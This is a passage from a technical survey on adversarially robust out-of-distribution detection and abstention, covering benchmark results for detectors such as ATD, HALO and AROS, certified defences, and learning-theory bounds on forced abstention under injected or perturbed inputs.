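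| HAT | 77.0 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 32.5 |
| OSAD | 69.8 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 15.4 |
| AOE | 78.0 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 28.5 |
| ALOE | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| Adversarially Trained Discriminator | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

The paper's main finding, that almost all earlier defences do worse than chance, applies to the last column. When the attacker altered only ordinary images, HAT, AOE and ALOE stayed above 50%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider attacks on one kind of input more realistic, and include the double attack to show how much the scores can change.

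Still, 66.4% is a weak result, and it depends on the scoring function. With Mahalanobis distance instead of softmax confidence, ALOE's AUROC was 36.9% under the inlier attack, compared with 82.7% on clean inputs. ALOE trains the softmax output to resist attack, which evidently does not make feature-space distances equally stable.

### The Adversarially Trained Discriminator

The Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD) separates detection from classification. It has three parts:

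- A classifier trained with HAT, minus its last layer, turns an image x into a feature vector f(x).
- A generator G turns random noise z into fake feature vectors.
- A discriminator D estimates the probability that a feature vector comes from an ordinary image.

The generator tries to produce vectors that fool the discriminator. The discriminator learns by maximising

E[log min D(f(x + δ))] + α · E[log(1 − max D(f(v + δ)))] + (1 − α) · E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

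where v is an outlier from a collection of food photographs and α is 0.5. The first term trains directly against forced abstention, because the minimum is the lowest familiarity score an attacker can give an ordinary image. The fake vectors need no extra perturbation, since the generator already designs them to deceive.

Most of the protection for ordinary images comes from the features. Under an inlier attack, the AUROC was 26.3% with a standard feature extractor, 74.1% with HAT features but no adversarial training of the discriminator, and 83.7% with the full method.

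Training a detector to resist attacks on outliers can make it more likely to reject perturbed ordinary inputs. In a two-dimensional example, Azizmalayeri and colleagues perturbed only the outliers during training, and the accepted region shrank around the ordinary points. An ordinary point could then move less before the detector rejected it. The weight α therefore controls a tradeoff between accepting perturbed outliers and rejecting perturbed ordinary inputs.

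ATD's AUROC also varied widely around its average, depending on the OOD collection. Under an inlier attack, it was 93.8% with handwritten digits as the outliers, but 58.0% with CIFAR-100 images, which look much more like CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 figure was down from 82.0% on clean images. When CIFAR-100 was the inlier dataset instead, the average AUROC under an inlier attack was 73.4%.

The detector withstood other attacks about as well. AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, lowered the inlier figure only from 83.7% to 83.4%, and perturbations computed on other models left it at 89.4% or higher. Adversarial training makes ATD's classifier less accurate. It labelled 84.7% of images correctly when the attacker targeted the detector.

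### Robust classification is not robust detection

A two-dimensional example in *HALO* shows that robust classification alone is not enough, even though robust features contribute much to ATD's performance. The example has two squares of known classes and two of outliers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained the same small network in four ways, perturbing different points in each.

| Points perturbed in training | Resists attacks on known classes | Resists attacks on outliers |
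|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| Known classes | yes | no |
| Outliers | no | yes |
| Both | yes | yes |

Training on perturbed inputs from the known classes taught the network to label them correctly wherever the attacker could move them. But it did not constrain the network's output around the outliers, so an attacker could move some of them to where the network was confident.

The third row is the more worrying for forced abstention, because a defence trained only against disguised outliers leaves ordinary inputs exposed, a weakness that ATOM showed on real images. In this example, the training in the second row, which keeps the whole output stable around ordinary inputs, also protects them from false rejection.

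But the network can still abstain on an input whose label is stable, because confidence falls below the threshold before the label changes. The two known classes are three units apart vertically, so an attacker who can move a point by 1.5 units can just reach the line halfway between them. With a threshold of 0.9, the network abstains in a strip around its class boundary, however thin. Protecting an input from abstention therefore requires slightly more space between classes than protecting its label does.

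### HALO

HALO (Helper-based Adversarial OOD detection) applies this lesson to images. It extends TRADES, the form of adversarial training that also gave CPR its best results on CIFAR-10. For an ordinary image, HALO's loss is

−log p_y(x) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) − γ · log p_h(x + 2δ),

where p is the vector of class probabilities and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The middle term penalises any change in the output, including a loss of confidence that leaves the label the same. The last term, the helper loss, comes from HAT. It doubles the perturbation and trains the network to give the label h that an ordinary, non-robust network assigns to x + δ. This discourages the network from staying stable far beyond the budget, which would cost clean accuracy.

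For an outlier v, the loss is

KL(p(v) ‖ u) + β · max KL(p(v) ‖ p(v + δ)),

where u is the uniform distribution. The first part makes the network uncertain about outliers, and the second keeps it uncertain under attack.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared the defences on CIFAR-10 against a 40-step PGD attack with perturbations of up to 8/255. The table gives their AUROC results, in per cent, averaged over six OOD collections.

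| Defence | Clean | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| TRADES | 72.0 | 57.6 | 60.5 | 46.1 |
| ALOE | 76.5 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 35.9 |
| ATD | 88.0 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 48.9 |
| HALO | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 61.8 |

TRADES, which uses no outliers in training, did better than ALOE under the inlier attack, so training on outliers does not guarantee protection for ordinary inputs. ATD's average depends heavily on handwritten digits. Under the inlier attack, it scored 96.6% on the digits and averaged 60.0% on the other five collections.

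ATD also did worse here than in its own paper, partly because Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained its feature extractor without the extra images the original had used. When both methods received extra data, ATD averaged 75.1% under an inlier attack and HALO averaged 80.0%.

HALO classified 84.22% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 80.57% for TRADES. The undefended network in the ALOE experiments was 94.08% accurate. The architectures differ, but adversarial training at 8/255 reduces accuracy far more than training at 1/255. The helper loss raised HALO's AUROC under an inlier attack from 75.7% to 77.6%, averaged over three runs. Adding a similar term for outliers lowered it to 70.5%.

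A designer can also weight the two stability terms differently. Favouring ordinary images raised the AUROC under an inlier attack from 77.58% to 77.99%, a gain too small to matter much in practice. Pushing either weight to an extreme made results worse.

Black-box attacks did less damage than white-box ones. With CIFAR-100 images as the outliers and maximum softmax probability as the score, HALO's AUROC was 66.0% under the white-box inlier attack, 78.3% when the perturbations came from ATD, and 77.4% under an attack that changed random squares of pixels. If HALO's robustness came only from obscuring the gradients that PGD uses, attacks that don't need those gradients would probably have done more damage than the white-box attack.

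Harder datasets remain a problem. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, HALO had an average AUROC of 52.0% under an inlier attack and a clean accuracy of 60.5%. When the outliers were CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC was 42.5%, lower than TRADES at 46.4%. Reducing the number of CIFAR-100 classes from 100 to 25 raised HALO's AUROC against CIFAR-10 only to 50.9%, so the number of classes explains only part of the difficulty.

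Traffic signs were much easier. The table shows AUROC in per cent with textures as the outliers and a budget of 8/255.

| Defence | Clean | Signs attacked | Textures attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 98.76 | 4.75 | 14.95 |
| TRADES | 93.79 | 82.74 | 76.21 |
| ALOE | 91.50 | 77.61 | 73.47 |
| ATD | 97.93 | 92.23 | 92.54 |
| HALO | 99.75 | 98.32 | 98.33 |

By the same calculation as for the undefended detector, HALO's result of 98.32% means that the share of attacked signs it rejects, multiplied by the share of textures it accepts, cannot exceed 1.68% (100% − 98.32%). An operator willing to accept 20% of textures could therefore set a threshold at which HALO rejects at most 8.4% of attacked signs. However, the threshold is usually chosen on clean images, and the figures do not include the share of signs HALO would reject at such a threshold.

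### Stable embeddings

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, took a different approach with a detector called AROS. It tries to undo the effect of a perturbation after the image has become a feature vector, an embedding. The method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier adversarially on the ordinary images and remove its last layer.
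2. Fit a Gaussian distribution to each class's feature vectors, and sample unlikely vectors from it to stand in for outliers.
3. Pass each vector through a neural ordinary differential equation, a network that specifies how the vector changes over time.
4. Classify the final vector as ordinary or OOD.

In step 3, the feature vector z changes according to dz/dt = h(z), where h is a learned function. A point z* is an equilibrium if h(z*) = 0, so a vector placed there does not move. Lyapunov's theory gives conditions under which nearby vectors move back towards the equilibrium. One sufficient condition is that every diagonal entry in the matrix of derivatives of h at z* is negative and has a larger absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

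If a single feature z follows dz/dt = −(z − z*), its displacement from the equilibrium z* is multiplied by e^−t after time t. AROS runs the equation for five units of time, so an initial displacement of 0.3 would shrink to about 0.002. This corrects an attack only if the feature vector is still in the region that flows towards its original equilibrium. If an attack moves an ordinary image's features across the border of that region, the same dynamics pull them towards the OOD side, and the detector falsely rejects the image.

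The training loss therefore penalises misclassification of ordinary and fake OOD vectors, places training vectors near equilibria and encourages the matrix condition. A final layer with orthogonal weights helps keep the ordinary and OOD equilibria apart.

Mirzaei and Mathis attacked ordinary and OOD images together, using 1,000 PGD steps and ten random starts. They limited perturbations to 8/255 for small images and 4/255 for ImageNet.

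| Ordinary data | OOD data | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.2 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 93.0 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.3 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet | textures | 78.3 | 69.2 |

In Mirzaei and Mathis's comparison, no other specialised OOD detector exceeded 37.8% in the first row under attack. SODEF, an earlier classifier with similar stable dynamics, reached 65.3% when they combined it with a standard OOD score. Lyons Keenan and colleagues later attacked both kinds of image on the same pair of datasets and measured 48.9% for HALO. AROS normally uses a much larger network, but it still scored 74.4% with a ResNet-18, the kind HALO used.

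These main results include no separate inlier attack. By the same argument as for ALOE, the figure under such an attack for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 should lie between 80.1% and 88.2%, but it does not give a false-rejection rate. The main results also omit the classifier's accuracy, so they show how the defense affects performance on clean images only for detection. The best undefended detector in the comparison had an AUROC of 100.0% on clean images for that pair and 1.8% under attack. Starting from a network already trained adversarially on ImageNet reduced the drop in detection performance on clean images, and one such version scored 93.1% on clean images and 79.5% under attack.

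AROS depends on both its robust features and its dynamics. Its AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 fell to 17.6% without the stability terms and to 56.7% without adversarial training of the classifier. Removing adversarial training also raised the clean AUROC to 90.1%.

A system that shrinks displacements also shrinks gradients, which can make PGD look weaker than it is, so Mirzaei and Mathis tried other attacks. An adaptive version of AutoAttack lowered the AUROC to 76.4%. With a budget of 16/255, white-box PGD lowered it to 70.3%, while three attacks that transferred perturbations from other models left it at 82.3% or more. This gap suggests that PGD's gradients are useful, although a better attack could still exist. The stability theorems don't rule one out either, because they describe small displacements around an equilibrium. The training loss only encourages the theorems'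 conditions at the training vectors, and it doesn't limit how far a pixel change can move an image's features.

### Interval bounds

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget can cause a particular failure. It therefore covers perturbations that PGD might miss, but only for that failure.

GOOD, which Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein introduced in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), uses interval bound propagation. If each input to a layer lies within r of a central value c, each output of the layer Wx + b lies within

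|W|r of Wc + b,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives a lowest and highest possible value for every logit. For a linear model it reproduces the exact budget ε‖w‖₁.

With several layers, the intervals become too wide because interval arithmetic ignores dependencies between units. For example, if two units both equal the same input, and that input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Training a network to have narrow intervals reduces this problem.

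GOOD applies the bounds to outliers. If lⱼ and uⱼ are the lowest and highest values of logit j, the confidence in class k cannot exceed

1 / (1 + Σⱼ≠ₖ exp(lⱼ − uₖ)).

With ten classes and every logit between −0.5 and 0.5, this upper limit on confidence is 0.23, so no permitted change could make a detector with a threshold of 0.9 accept the image. GOOD trains the network to keep the limit low around outliers, so its certificate covers attacks meant to get outliers accepted. The certificate does not guarantee that the detector will accept an ordinary image.

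The same intervals could provide that guarantee. The confidence in class k is always at least

1 / (1 + Σⱼ≠ₖ exp(uⱼ − lₖ)).

A proof that a classifier's label will not change is weaker than a proof that the system will answer. Suppose a certificate guarantees that, under attack, the top logit of a stop-sign image stays between 6 and 8 and the other nine stay between −1 and 1. The confidence is then at least 0.94, so an attacker cannot force abstention at a threshold of 0.9. If each interval is one unit wider at both ends, the guaranteed confidence falls to 0.69. The label still cannot change, because the top logit is at least 5 and the others are at most 2, but the certificate no longer rules out abstention.

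### Randomised smoothing

DISTRO, from Franco, Korth and colleagues' *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), uses randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, removes the noise from each copy with a diffusion model, and combines the classifier's outputs. Averaging over noise limits how quickly the result can change as the image changes, whatever the network's architecture.

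DISTRO guarantees a limit on how confident the smoothed classifier can become on outliers, and it certifies the predicted label for ordinary images. The label certificate is more than GOOD provides for ordinary images, but it does not guarantee that the detector will accept them.

Smoothing could also certify acceptance. Let s(x) be a familiarity score between 0 and 1, and let S(x) be its average over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If S(x) is above the threshold θ, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

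σ · (Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − Φ⁻¹(θ))

can push the smoothed score below θ. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, a score of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.80, the guaranteed distance is 0.20. Raising the threshold to 0.90 reduces it to 0.09. In practice the system estimates S(x) from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and each decision requires many runs of the network.

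These guarantees are hard to compare with the attacks above because they use Euclidean distance. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74. If every value changes by the same amount, a certified distance of 0.20 covers only about 0.9/255 per value. Covering 8/255 with the same score and threshold would require a σ of about 2.2, more than twice the full range of a pixel, and that much noise would obscure the image.

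Stoica and colleagues' May 2026 framework also builds on smoothing. They attack ordinary and OOD images separately, and this comparison is needed to tell whether smoothing reduces false rejection or only the acceptance of disguised outliers.

For now, adversarial training gives better measured results than certification at the usual budget of 8/255, where Azizmalayeri and colleagues judge that certified defences, including GOOD, cannot compete. An operator can therefore choose a detector that withstands the inlier attacks researchers have tried, or one with a certificate for a narrower claim. Neither GOOD nor DISTRO provides a proof that the detector will accept a slightly altered stop sign.

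## What learning theory guarantees about forced abstention

A certificate covers one trained network and small changes to one input. Results in learning theory are more general because they hold for a learning algorithm on any data distribution. Some of them bound how often an attacker can make a system reject ordinary inputs.

An attacker can cause such rejections either by altering the input that the system will judge, as in the image attacks described earlier, or by sending other inputs that change where the system abstains. For example, if a sign reader adjusts its detector to the pictures it receives, an attacker might make it reject an ordinary, unaltered stop sign by sending it many pictures of odd but genuine signs.

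The theorems give much stronger guarantees against injected inputs than against altered ones. None of them guarantees that a system will classify a slightly altered stop sign rather than abstain.

### Arbitrary test inputs

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) study a learner whose training inputs come from a distribution P. An attacker can choose any test inputs, with no perturbation budget. The learner sees the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides which to reject. The correct labelling rule must belong to a known class of classifiers and stay the same between training and testing.

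The guarantee depends on how flexible the class of classifiers is. A class shatters a set of inputs if its members can label those inputs in every possible way. The VC dimension of the class, written d, is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, classifiers that label one interval of a line positive and everything else negative can label two points in all four ways, but cannot label three points positive, negative, positive from left to right, so d is 2.

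Suppose the training data for such a classifier include positives at 4, 5 and 6 and negatives at 1 and 9. The interval must start between 1 and 4 and end between 6 and 9. A learner that rejects test inputs in those two gaps makes no mistakes, whatever the attacker submits. It also rejects few ordinary inputs when it has plenty of training data. Suppose 1,001 inputs are drawn from P and the learner trains on all but one of them. The remaining input can fall in a gap only if it is one of the two outermost positives or the two negatives nearest to them. A new ordinary input therefore has at most a 4 in 1,001 chance of rejection, or about 0.4%, provided the sample contains at least two positives.

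If all 1,000 training inputs are negative, the positive interval could lie in any of the 1,001 gaps around them. The learner can reject only the gaps that contain more than 30 test inputs and answer "negative" elsewhere, since rejecting every gap would mean rejecting everything. The true interval lies inside one gap, so the learner makes at most 30 mistakes.

This rule lets the attacker force abstentions by crowding a gap with test inputs. Closing a gap takes 31 inputs, so an attacker who supplies a batch of 1,000 can close 32 gaps. If these are the gaps where ordinary inputs fall most often, they contain about 14% of ordinary inputs on average. If the learner allowed only 10 mistakes, the attacker could close 90 gaps, which contain about 31%. The learner can reduce forced abstention by tolerating more mistakes.

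Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class with a finite VC dimension:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for another classifier that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a share η of the test inputs, counting only disagreements on inputs not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2.
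4. If there is none, use h to label the remaining inputs.

The correct rule is one of the classifiers that step 2 searches, so the search would not have ended if h still accepted and misclassified more than a fraction η of the test inputs. Each round rejects more than a fraction η of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/η rounds. The algorithm never rejects a training input, so it rarely rejects new inputs from P, which resemble the training inputs.

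With n training inputs and n test inputs from any other distribution Q, the theorem sets

η = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on Q is at most 2η and the rejection rate on P is at most η. For intervals, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, these limits are 26% and 13%. With a million inputs of each kind, they fall to 3.1% and 1.5%. Much of this slowness is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can bring the combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √(d/n). Without an attacker, the error bound for ordinary learning shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to d/n.

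A similar bound holds when an attacker who knows the training data, h and the algorithm replaces any number of inputs in a batch drawn from P. False rejections here are rejected inputs that the attacker did not replace. The bound protects against injected inputs by limiting how many unchanged inputs the attacker can get rejected by replacing others.

The theorem does not limit how many of the attacker's own inputs the learner rejects. If the attacker submits only points in the gaps between known positives and negatives, the learner has to reject nearly all of them or risk many mistakes. In general, the rejection rate on Q can exceed the rate on P by up to the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An attacker who replaces 30% of a batch can therefore raise the batch's rejection rate by up to 30 percentage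 points.

The theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues allows the learner to reject any of the attacker's inputs, including a stop sign altered by one brightness level. It covers changes of any size and does not distinguish an altered stop sign from a random picture. Tramèr's reduction implies that many rejections of slightly altered inputs are avoidable in principle, but it does not apply to larger changes.

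Rejectron also requires the test inputs as a batch. If the rejection rule were fixed in advance, an attacker who found one input that h mislabels could submit it a thousand times, and the rule would accept every copy. Rejectron can detect the cluster and reject it. Batch processing suits a service that reviews the day's uploads every evening, but not a car that has to read each sign as it appears.

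The guarantees also depend on the assumption that some classifier in the class labels every input correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below something on the order of √0.01, or 10%.

### Putting a price on abstention

In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) penalise the learner for every abstention, including those on altered inputs. As in Chow's rule, a wrong answer incurs a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of c. Their learner chooses where to abstain so as to minimise its worst-case loss on the test batch, given that any classifier that fits the training data could be the correct one.

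If an attacker replaces some of the n test inputs, the average cost is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

c · (share of inputs replaced) + (2d log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

The first term is the loss the learner would incur if it knew which inputs the attacker had replaced and abstained on exactly those. The second term shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, as in ordinary learning. Kalai and Kanade avoid the slower √(d/n) rate because they bound one total loss instead of bounding errors on Q and rejections on P separately.

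The formula also limits the number of abstentions. If c = 0.1, d = 2, δ = 0.05 and the attacker replaces 2,000 inputs in a batch of 10,000, the average cost is at most 0.026, so the learner abstains on at most about 2,615 inputs. Each replaced input raises this limit by one, so the attacker cannot cause many abstentions by replacing a few inputs. But the theorem doesn't determine which inputs the learner rejects. If the learner answered all the replaced inputs correctly, all 2,615 abstentions could be on ordinary inputs.

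### Injected inputs with true labels

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that must decide on one input at a time. In each of T rounds, the attacker either injects an input of their choice or lets one be drawn from a fixed distribution. The learner answers 0 or 1, or abstains, and then sees the correct label. It never finds out which inputs the attacker injected. Even injected inputs are labelled correctly, unlike the poisoned examples that plant a backdoor.

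The learner has two kinds of error:

misclassification error = number of rounds with a wrong answer

abstention error = number of natural rounds on which the learner abstains

Wrong answers count as errors on every round, but abstaining on an injected input carries no penalty. The attacker cannot alter a natural input and must decide whether to inject before seeing the natural input that would otherwise be drawn. Abstention error therefore measures the harm from injected inputs, though it also includes abstentions that would have happened without an attacker.

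The simplest example is a threshold on a line, where every input above some unknown point is positive. A learner that abstains whenever an input falls between the highest known negative and the lowest known positive never gives a wrong answer. Injected inputs have true labels, so they can only narrow this gap. The nth natural input can fall in the gap only if it is the closest natural input so far on its side of the threshold, which has a probability of at most 2/n. Over 10,000 natural rounds, these probabilities add up to fewer than 20 expected abstentions. If the learner could not abstain, the attacker could keep injecting inputs inside the gap and cause a mistake almost every time.

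A learner that answers only when it is certain fails for intervals. If every label so far is negative, a small positive interval could lie between any two inputs, so the learner would abstain on every new input. It does better to answer "negative" between two neighbouring negatives and accept one mistake when an input first falls inside the interval.

When the learner knows the natural distribution, Goel and colleagues generalise this idea by measuring how much uncertainty remains. Let V be the set of classifiers that fit all the labels so far, and let ρₖ(V) be the probability that V shatters k new natural inputs. The learner starts with k = d and handles each input x as follows:

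1. Compute ρₖ for the classifiers in V that label x as 0, and again for those that label it as 1.
2. If both values are at least 60% of ρₖ(V), abstain.
3. Otherwise, give the label with the larger value.
4. After seeing the true label, remove the classifiers that got it wrong. If ρₖ is now negligible, lower k by one.

Each mistake leaves the learner with the smaller value and so cuts ρₖ by at least 40%, which can happen only a limited number of times before ρₖ becomes negligible. The learner rarely abstains on natural inputs, because an input that keeps both values high must turn many shattered sets of k inputs into shattered sets of k + 1 inputs. The learner moves down to k only after shattered sets of k + 1 inputs have become rare.

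Goel and colleagues originally bounded expected mistakes by d² log T and expected false abstentions by 6d. The bound on false abstentions does not grow with T, so a longer attack cannot push their expected number above 6d.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved both bounds by summing ρₖ over all k, with weights βᵏ, instead of handling one value at a time. The learner then makes at most d log(1 + β) / log(4/3) mistakes and, in expectation, at most 2T/β false abstentions. For a linear classifier with 49 features, which has a VC dimension of 50, the original bounds over a million rounds are about 34,500 mistakes and 300 false abstentions. With β = T, the new bounds are about 2,400 mistakes and 2 false abstentions.

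### When the learner does not know what is natural

These learners need to compute exact probabilities under the natural distribution. These are hard to estimate because most operators have only a history of inputs, some of which may come from an attacker. For example, a learner could leave out each past input in turn and check how often the others determine its label. An attacker can distort this estimate by injecting copies of one input. Each copy determines the label of the others, so the share of inputs with determined labels rises even though the copies add no information about natural inputs.

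For classes with a VC dimension of 1, such as thresholds, Goel and colleagues found a learner that does not need to be given the distribution. A parameter *a* sets how much evidence the learner requires before it answers. Over *T* rounds, it makes at most 2*T*/*a* expected mistakes and *a* · log *T* expected false abstentions. For 10,000 rounds, *a* = 33 gives limits of about 606 mistakes and 304 false abstentions. Raising *a* to 100 lowers the first limit to 200 but raises the second to about 921. With the best choice of *a*, both limits grow roughly as √*T*, much faster than the log *T* possible when the learner is given the distribution.

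*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that this gap is unavoidable. For one class with a VC dimension of 1, an attacker can force any learner that doesn't know the distribution to make on the order of √T errors, counting both kinds.

In their proof, the inputs are the nodes of a large tree, and the correct rule labels the nodes along one hidden path from the root as positive. With 10,000 rounds, the attacker uses 100 blocks of 100 rounds each. In each block, the inputs are random children of the latest node on the path, which has 100 children, only one of them positive. The inputs are natural in one randomly chosen block and injected in all the others.

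The learner cannot tell which block is natural. If it abstains, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the round is natural and the abstention counts, and if it answers "negative" before the positive child has appeared, the chance of a mistake is also about 1 in 100. Finding the positive child helps only within that block, because the next block has new children. About a third of blocks never show the positive child, so the risk continues in many rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected total is on the order of 100 errors.

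The attacker succeeds here by injecting inputs that look as natural as the real ones, without altering any real inputs. The learner cannot be cautious about the injected inputs without also being cautious about the real ones. Knowing the distribution would solve the problem, but Edelman and Goel leave open how many clean samples an operator would need to get close to the same protection.

### Attackable samples

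Edelman and Goel also give a general learner for unknown distributions. It keeps a score, called a potential, of how much the history leaves undecided. For every group of k past examples, the learner measures how uncertain their labels would be given only the rest of the history, and the potential is the sum of these measurements.

For each new input, the learner calculates how much the potential would fall if the label were positive and how much if it were negative. If both falls are smaller than a, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label with the smaller fall, so every mistake lowers the potential by at least a. The potential can rise by only a limited amount in each round and never drops below zero, which limits the number of mistakes. When k = 1 and each example contributes at most 1 to the potential, the learner makes at most T/a mistakes.

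To limit false abstentions, Edelman and Goel use the idea of an attackable sample, from Goel and colleagues. A natural sample is attackable if, given the other natural samples, the attacker could make the learner abstain on it by injecting some set of truthfully labelled inputs. This definition favours the attacker, who can tailor the injected inputs to that sample, although in the actual game the attacker must inject the inputs before nature draws the sample.

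In the threshold example, only the two natural inputs closest to the threshold are attackable. Every other input has a natural neighbour on the side nearer the threshold. That neighbour's label determines the input's label, and no true label can change that.

Suppose at most A of any n natural samples are attackable. The samples come from the same distribution in random order, so the latest one is attackable with probability at most A/n. Summing over all T rounds gives an abstention error of at most about A log T, whatever inputs the attacker injects. It then remains only to prove that A is small, which requires a suitable measure of uncertainty for each class.

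Edelman and Goel found such measures for classes in which a few examples can certify the label of another. For linear classifiers in the plane, which label everything on one side of a line as positive, the certificate records which of two points the classifier scores higher. This gives combined errors of about T^(2/3). Earlier work had shown that, without abstention, an attacker who adds correctly labelled training points can defeat any learner for this class. That attacker may inject any number of points to spoil one prediction, whereas in Edelman and Goel's setting an attacker who uses hundreds of injections on one natural input causes only one error, provided the learner handles the injected inputs safely.

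### The exchange rate between mistakes and abstentions

The best possible bounds depend on whether the attacker is oblivious or adaptive. An oblivious attacker chooses all the injected inputs, and when to inject them, before the first round. An adaptive attacker can base these choices on the learner's answers and earlier natural inputs.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension when the learner does not know the distribution. It covers oblivious attackers. Nine months later, Blanchard and colleagues replaced it with a guarantee that has the best possible rate. The table shows how the combined errors grow with the number of rounds, T, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column gives the value of the power of T alone when T is one million.

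| Class | Attacker | Combined errors | Power of T | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension 1 | adaptive | √T | 1,000 | Goel and colleagues |
| Linear classifiers in the plane | adaptive | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | Edelman and Goel |
| Any class with VC dimension d | oblivious | d² T^(3/4) | 31,623 | Yu and Blanchard |
| Any class with VC dimension d | oblivious | √(dT) | 1,000 | Blanchard and colleagues |
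| Linear classifiers with p features | adaptive | p⁵ √T | 1,000 | Blanchard and colleagues |

The factor p⁵ makes the last guarantee weak in practice. With ten features, p⁵ is 100,000, so the bound exceeds T, the number of rounds, until T reaches ten billion. For adaptive attackers, these results also cover only classes with enough structure, not every class with a finite VC dimension.

Blanchard and colleagues prove a lower bound on the tradeoff between false abstentions and mistakes. For some class with VC dimension d, any learner that keeps its expected false abstentions to A, where A is at least d, must make on the order of dT/A mistakes against some oblivious attacker. Halving the allowed false abstentions therefore doubles this minimum. An operator can choose any tradeoff that meets the bound but cannot do better without knowing more about the natural distribution.

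All these learners except the last in the table see the correct label even after abstaining. This is realistic for a processor that guesses which branch of a program will run next, because it soon finds out which one ran whether or not it guessed. But a car that declines to read a sign may never learn what the sign was. Blanchard and colleagues show that hiding the label after an abstention makes little difference against oblivious attackers, because their modified learner updates its set of classifiers only after a mistake, when it always sees the label.

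### Noisy labels

The results for injected inputs assume that every label is correct. Heinzler's (2025) ETH Zürich master's thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, corrects inaccuracies in Goel and colleagues' proofs and extends the threshold example to labels that are sometimes wrong by chance.

A single wrong label can make the simple threshold learner confidently wrong. Suppose the true threshold is 0.5 and a natural input at 0.8 is labeled "negative" by accident. The learner then places the threshold above 0.8 and confidently mislabels everything between 0.5 and 0.8. A learner that faces noise needs several labels to agree before it rules anything out, so it stays uncertain over a wider region and abstains there for longer. Heinzler proves limits on both kinds of error for a learner of this type when every label has the same chance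 of being flipped. The thesis discusses how to go beyond this cautious type of learner but does not provide a general theory for other classes.

### Attacks in random directions

The remaining theorems concern attackers who alter the test input. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that a classifier must abstain to withstand one such attack. The attacker can move an input's feature vector any distance, but only along a random direction or within a random subspace.

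A classifier that always answers must divide the whole feature space among its classes, so at least one class gets no more than half of any very large ball around the data. If an attacker moves an input of that class far enough in a random direction, the classifier will assign it to another class with a probability of about one half or more, however well separated the classes are.

Balcan and colleagues avoid the problem with a classifier that finds the nearest training example and uses its label only if the distance is less than τ. Otherwise it abstains. To cause an accepted error, the attacker now has to pass within τ of a training example from another class. Let r be the distance to the closest such example, m the number of training examples and n the number of features. For a single random direction, the probability that the attacker can succeed is at most about

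m · (Cτ/r)ⁿ⁻¹,

where C is a constant, plus a term that also shrinks quickly as n grows. The reason is geometric. If τ is a tenth of r, a random line through the input comes within τ of one particular example 6.4% of the time in two dimensions and 0.5% of the time in three. Each further dimension reduces the chance roughly tenfold.

The attacker can force the same classifier to abstain on every input. They can move an input as far as they like, and moving it far enough in any direction takes it far from every training example, where the classifier abstains. Balcan and colleagues count only accepted errors as failures under attack.

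Their bound on false abstention applies to unaltered inputs. Suppose a limited number of balls with radius τ/2 contain a share 1 − δ of ordinary feature vectors, and each ball is sufficiently likely to contain a training example. Any two points in the same ball are at most τ apart, so an ordinary input that shares a ball with a training example is close enough to get an answer. With high probability, the classifier then abstains on at most a share δ of ordinary inputs. A smaller τ protects better against accepted errors, but covering the same data then takes more balls, so the classifier needs more training examples or abstains more often.

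### Enlarging the region of abstention

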